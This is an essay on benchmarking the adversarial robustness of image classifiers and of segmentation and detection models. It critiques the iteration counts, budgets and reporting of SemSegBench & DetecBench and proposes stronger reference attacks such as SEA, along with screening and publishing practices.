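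RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. It uses one perturbation budget for each dataset and norm, such as 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet under the ℓ∞ norm. A defence may resist these four attacks but fail against another, so RobustBench also accepts results from adaptive attacks, which researchers design for a particular defence. If an adaptive attack reduces a model's accuracy further than AutoAttack does, RobustBench uses the lower score, so a model's rank can fall years after publication.

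According to Scionis and colleagues, AutoAttack was still the de facto standard for classifiers as of July 2026. They want to replace its single budget, and ran it at ten budgets per norm on 30 models. As the budget changed, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved at least five places in the ranking under the ℓ2 norm, and all ten ImageNet models moved at least two under the ℓ∞ norm.

Their alternative scores the whole curve of accuracy against perturbation budget. For every image, they take the size of the largest perturbation that any model in the pool withstood, and they use these sizes to draw the curve of an imaginary best model. A real model's score is the area under its curve divided by the area under the imaginary one. The best CIFAR-10 model under the ℓ∞ limit scores 87.7%.

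This avoids choosing a budget, but the score depends on which other models are in the pool. Adding a stronger model lowers the scores of all the others. The ensembles used to compute the scores also include only gradient-based attacks, so they lack the protection against gradient masking that Square gives AutoAttack.

### The attacks in dense-prediction benchmarks

Dense prediction does not yet seem to have a leaderboard as well established as RobustBench. The largest attempt is *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), with 6,139 evaluations of segmentation models and object detectors under attacks and image corruptions. It attacks segmentation models with PGD, SegPGD and CosPGD, and detectors with PGD and BIM, which is PGD without the random start. The main results use 20 iterations at 8/255 with a fixed step size of 0.01. A model's "reliability measure" is its lowest score under any of these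 attacks.

The paper defends 20 iterations by citing earlier work that found this number sufficient, especially for comparing models. It adds that its attacks on detectors seem to level off after ten. But DDC-AT and a rival PSPNet swapped ranks between 20 and 40 steps of PGD, and a plateau shows only that the attack has stopped improving. The paper also argues that generic attacks are good enough because its focus is relative performance. That would be true if an attack fell short by the same amount on every model, but the segmentation re-tests show that it doesn't.

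The benchmark did not run SEA. Its appendix instead collects published results for three defended models. The PIR-AT UPerNet has an mIoU of 43.7% under CosPGD with APGD and 34.6% under SEA. The same table lists the DDC-AT PSPNet at 23.0% under ten iterations of CosPGD. SEA reduces the PSPNet's mIoU to zero, but a reader of the table could conclude that it is two thirds as robust as the UPerNet.

The table also contains copying errors. It lists the UPerNet's mIoU as 79.5% under one attack, above its clean mIoU of 75.2%, evidently because someone swapped mIoU and accuracy. It also labels the SEA result "100 iterations", while Croce and colleagues ran 300 for each of three losses.

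Mask2Former, a segmentation model that predicts whole masks instead of classifying each pixel separately, looked slightly more robust than the other models after 20 iterations of PGD. But 40 iterations at a budget of only 2/255 reduced its mIoU to 0.35%, compared with 3.8% for a small SegFormer. The paper concluded that Mask2Former is "merely harder to attack". The true mIoU of that Mask2Former at the larger budget of 8/255 is therefore also at most 0.35%, regardless of what the 20-iteration attack measured.

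The main text nevertheless cites Mask2Former's higher robustness as evidence that architecture matters more than size. The comparison also favoured Mask2Former because its reliability measure comes from PGD alone, while the other segmentation models were scored on their worst result across three attacks. SegPGD and CosPGD need a loss for each pixel, which Mask2Former's implementation does not provide.

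The benchmark's negative finding, that nearly all the segmentation models fail at 8/255, is much stronger, because a better attack could only lower their scores further. But scores close to zero can't be used to rank models or find correlations with clean performance. Budgets below 1/255 would have separated the standard models.

The paper did find a strong correlation between clean mIoU and robustness under an ℓ2 limit, where the models seemed slightly more robust. However, that limit may be far tighter than the ℓ∞ one. The paper gives it as 64, which presumably refers to colour values from 0 to 255 and equals a Euclidean length of 0.25 on the scale from 0 to 1. An ℓ∞ perturbation of 8/255 on a 512 × 512 colour image can have a length of 28, about 110 times as much. The apparent robustness may therefore come from the tighter limit.

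A few detectors with large backbones, including MM Grounding DINO and GLIP, stood out for their robustness under attack. They are good candidates for testing with stronger attacks, since *SemSegBench & DetecBench* warns that its generic attacks may miss weaknesses specific to detection.

Optical flow needs a different reference attack because SEA's losses require classes. A benchmark such as FlowBench, whose code and weights Agnihotri and colleagues have released, could use PCFA alongside long runs of targeted CosPGD.

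### What to run

A segmentation benchmark should run the same reference attack on every model it ranks as robust. Otherwise a defence can rank highly because its developers chose an attack that suits it. The 2024 version of SEA is the natural starting point, since its code is public and it attacks both accuracy and mIoU. Adding a run of TsallisPGD would strengthen its attack on accuracy. The benchmark should also accept any stronger attack result, as RobustBench does, if the submitter provides perturbed images that others can check.

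Before using the attack, the organisers should compare it with a stronger one on standard models to catch faulty code. They should repeat this whenever they change the library or add an architecture. For Mask2Former, they would have to write a suitable loss or list the model separately from those tested with the full set of attacks.

A benchmark needs several budgets because the ranking of models can change from one budget to another, even under a strong attack. The table shows the share of pixels that two PIR-AT models from Croce and colleagues classify correctly on ADE20K under SEA.

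| Model | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UPerNet | 70.5% | 55.5% | 26.4% | 3.1% |
| Segmenter | 69.1% | 55.3% | 33.3% | 8.9% |

At 4/255 the two models have nearly the same accuracy, but the UPerNet has a higher mIoU (17.2% against 14.9%). At 8/255 the Segmenter is almost 7 points more accurate and has a slightly higher mIoU. A leaderboard that used only one budget would therefore favour the UPerNet at 4/255 and the Segmenter at 8/255.

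Each extra budget needs a new run of SEA. However, a perturbation from the run at 4/255 is also valid at 8/255, so the evaluator can include it when choosing the worst result for each image. This takes one forward pass and ensures that measured accuracy never rises with the budget.

The benchmark should also plot the score against the number of iterations, which would have immediately shown that DDC-AT's robustness was overstated. With APGD, each point on the plot needs a separate run. Croce and colleagues tested SEA with 50, 100, 200, 300 and 500 iterations for each of its three losses, a total of 3,450 gradient steps per image. These runs on 100 random images would take about a quarter of the computation of one full SEA evaluation on Pascal VOC.

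### The cost of a strong attack

The table shows the computation needed to test one model at one budget on the 1,449 validation images of Pascal VOC. A gradient step is one forward and one backward pass for one image. For illustration, the times assume ten steps per second, but actual speed varies widely with the model and hardware.

| Attack | Steps per image | Steps in total | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
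| PGD, 10 steps | 10 | 14,490 | 24 minutes |
| PGD, SegPGD and CosPGD, 20 steps each | 60 | 86,940 | 2.4 hours |
| TsallisPGD, 300 steps | 300 | 434,700 | 12 hours |
| SEA | 900 | 1,304,100 | 36 hours |

SEA takes 90 times as much compute as ten-step PGD and 15 times as much as the three short attacks in *SemSegBench & DetecBench*. A day and a half per budget is practical for one new defence, particularly as adversarial training takes far longer than ordinary training. Under the same assumption, evaluating 76 models at three budgets would take about 340 days on one processor.

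SEA's 900 steps take about 1,800 forward and backward passes, which is not many by the standards of classification, where AutoAttack takes up to 6,687 in the example above. But each pass takes more computation in segmentation because the images and networks are larger. SEA also can't drop an image after a partial success and could stop only once every pixel was misclassified.

### Screening and random subsets

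A benchmark can avoid most of this computation by running a fast attack first. It drops any model that scores below a chosen threshold, because a stronger attack could only lower the score. It then runs the full evaluation on the remaining models. If the fast attack is weak, some fragile models will pass the first round, which wastes computation but does not exclude a robust model.

Suppose a benchmark screens 76 models on Pascal VOC with a 30-step attack, and six score above the robustness threshold. Screening takes 3.3 million gradient steps, and running SEA on those six takes 7.8 million. Running SEA on all 76 would take 99 million, so screening first saves almost 90% of the steps. CosPGD is a reasonable choice for screening because it works faster than SegPGD. The benchmark should list the rejected models as "below the threshold" and not rank them by their screening scores.

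Scionis and colleagues suggest a similar shortcut for comparing a new classifier with an established one. They first attack the new model with 4,000 queries per image. If its curve is already below the established model's curve at 12,000 queries, they reject the new model and skip the remaining 8,000 queries.

This shortcut is safe only if the established model's score is close to its true robustness. On Pascal VOC, DDC-AT scored 19.0% mIoU under 20-step PGD, while the PIR-AT PSPNet scored 11.2% under SEA. An evaluator who used DDC-AT's score as the one to beat would reject the PIR-AT model, even though it is more robust. Comparing a new model with a fixed threshold avoids this risk.

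Testing a random subset of images also saves computation. The standard error of the average pixel accuracy is s/√n, where n is the number of images and s is the standard deviation of per-image accuracy. If s is 25 points, 150 images give a 95% confidence interval of about ±4 points, which is narrow enough to detect a collapse like DDC-AT's but too wide to distinguish two good defences.

Testing both models on the same images makes the comparison more precise, because some images are hard for every model. If the difference between two models has a standard deviation of 10 points across images, 150 images are enough to estimate the average difference to within about 1.6 points at 95% confidence. The organisers should draw the subset before anyone sees results and publish the list of images.

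Small subsets work less well for class-wise mIoU. Pascal VOC images contain about 1.4 object classes on average, so each of the 20 classes would appear in only about ten of 150 images on average, and rarer classes in fewer. Resampling the images many times and recomputing mIoU each time gives a rough uncertainty interval.

The confidence interval on a robustness score reflects only the uncertainty from testing a sample of images. A score of 40% ± 4 means that the same attack would probably give a score between 36% and 44% on the full test set, but the true robustness could still be 5% if the attack is weak.

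### What to publish with each score

A score should come with enough detail for someone else to reproduce it and later lower it with a stronger attack. For the smaller PIR-AT UPerNet, an entry would read roughly as follows: 34.6% class-wise mIoU on central crops of the 1,449 Pascal VOC validation images, ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, SEA (2024 version), three losses with 300 iterations each, tested in 2024. The entry should also identify the exact model file and the version of the attack code.

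The date matters because attacks improve. In 2026, the combined attacks from Matyasko and colleagues lowered this model's accuracy slightly further. Readers can easily mistake an undated score for the current best estimate when it predates several attacks. Dates and versions are especially useful in *SemSegBench & DetecBench*, which can return stored results to save users from repeating an evaluation.

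The re-tests of DDC-AT were possible because its model files were public. SegPGD-AT had no public model files, so Croce and colleagues could only copy its published mIoU into their table, with an asterisk to show that it came from a weaker attack. A leaderboard should mark such scores in the same way or list them separately.

A score is easier to update when the benchmark reports results for individual images. For each attack and budget, it can store the number of true positives, false positives and false negatives for every class in every image. On Pascal VOC, that is 1,449 images × 21 classes × 3 counts, or about 91,000 numbers. From these, anyone can compute accuracy and both kinds of mIoU, with or without the background, and choose their own rule for absent classes.

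If someone later develops a better attack, they can run it alone and combine its counts with the stored ones. AttackBench already works in a similar way for classifiers. Cinà and colleagues explain that adding an attack updates the combined results and ranking without rerunning the earlier attacks.

Releasing the perturbed images would let others check that each perturbation stays within the budget. At 473 × 473 pixels, a full set takes about 1 GB uncompressed with one byte per colour value. But ordinary image files store whole numbers, which would round away a perturbation of 0.25/255, so tests at such small budgets need a format that stores fractions.

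### When a fast attack is enough

Fast attacks let researchers test many more models. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* could not have covered so many architectures with SEA on the same hardware, and even its short attacks took too much compute to run on some of the largest detectors. Its results show that fragility is widespread, which a thorough study of three models could not have shown. Developers can also use a fast attack to notice when a change has made a model much weaker.

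Real attackers often have less access to the model than the ones in these tests, but that is a poor reason to stop PGD after 20 steps. An attacker who can compute 20 gradients can usually compute 900. At ten steps per second, that takes 90 seconds per image, and the attacker may need only one image, while the evaluator has to attack 1,449. If the realistic attacker has no access to gradients, the benchmark should test a black-box attack with a stated number of queries.

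A benchmark should give its score a name that matches the test. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* presents its reliability measure as showing a method's worst-case performance. Its notation records the norm, the budget and the number of iterations, which is good practice, but 20 iterations of generic attacks can't establish a worst case. An accurate name would be "lowest mIoU under 20 steps of PGD, SegPGD and CosPGD".

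The difference matters if regulators or customers rely on the score. Cinà and colleagues point to the European AI Act, which sets robustness requirements for high-risk systems, and warn that a certificate may be invalid if the attack behind it was ineffective. A manufacturer could truthfully report that a segmentation model resists 20 steps of PGD, but an attacker could run more steps.
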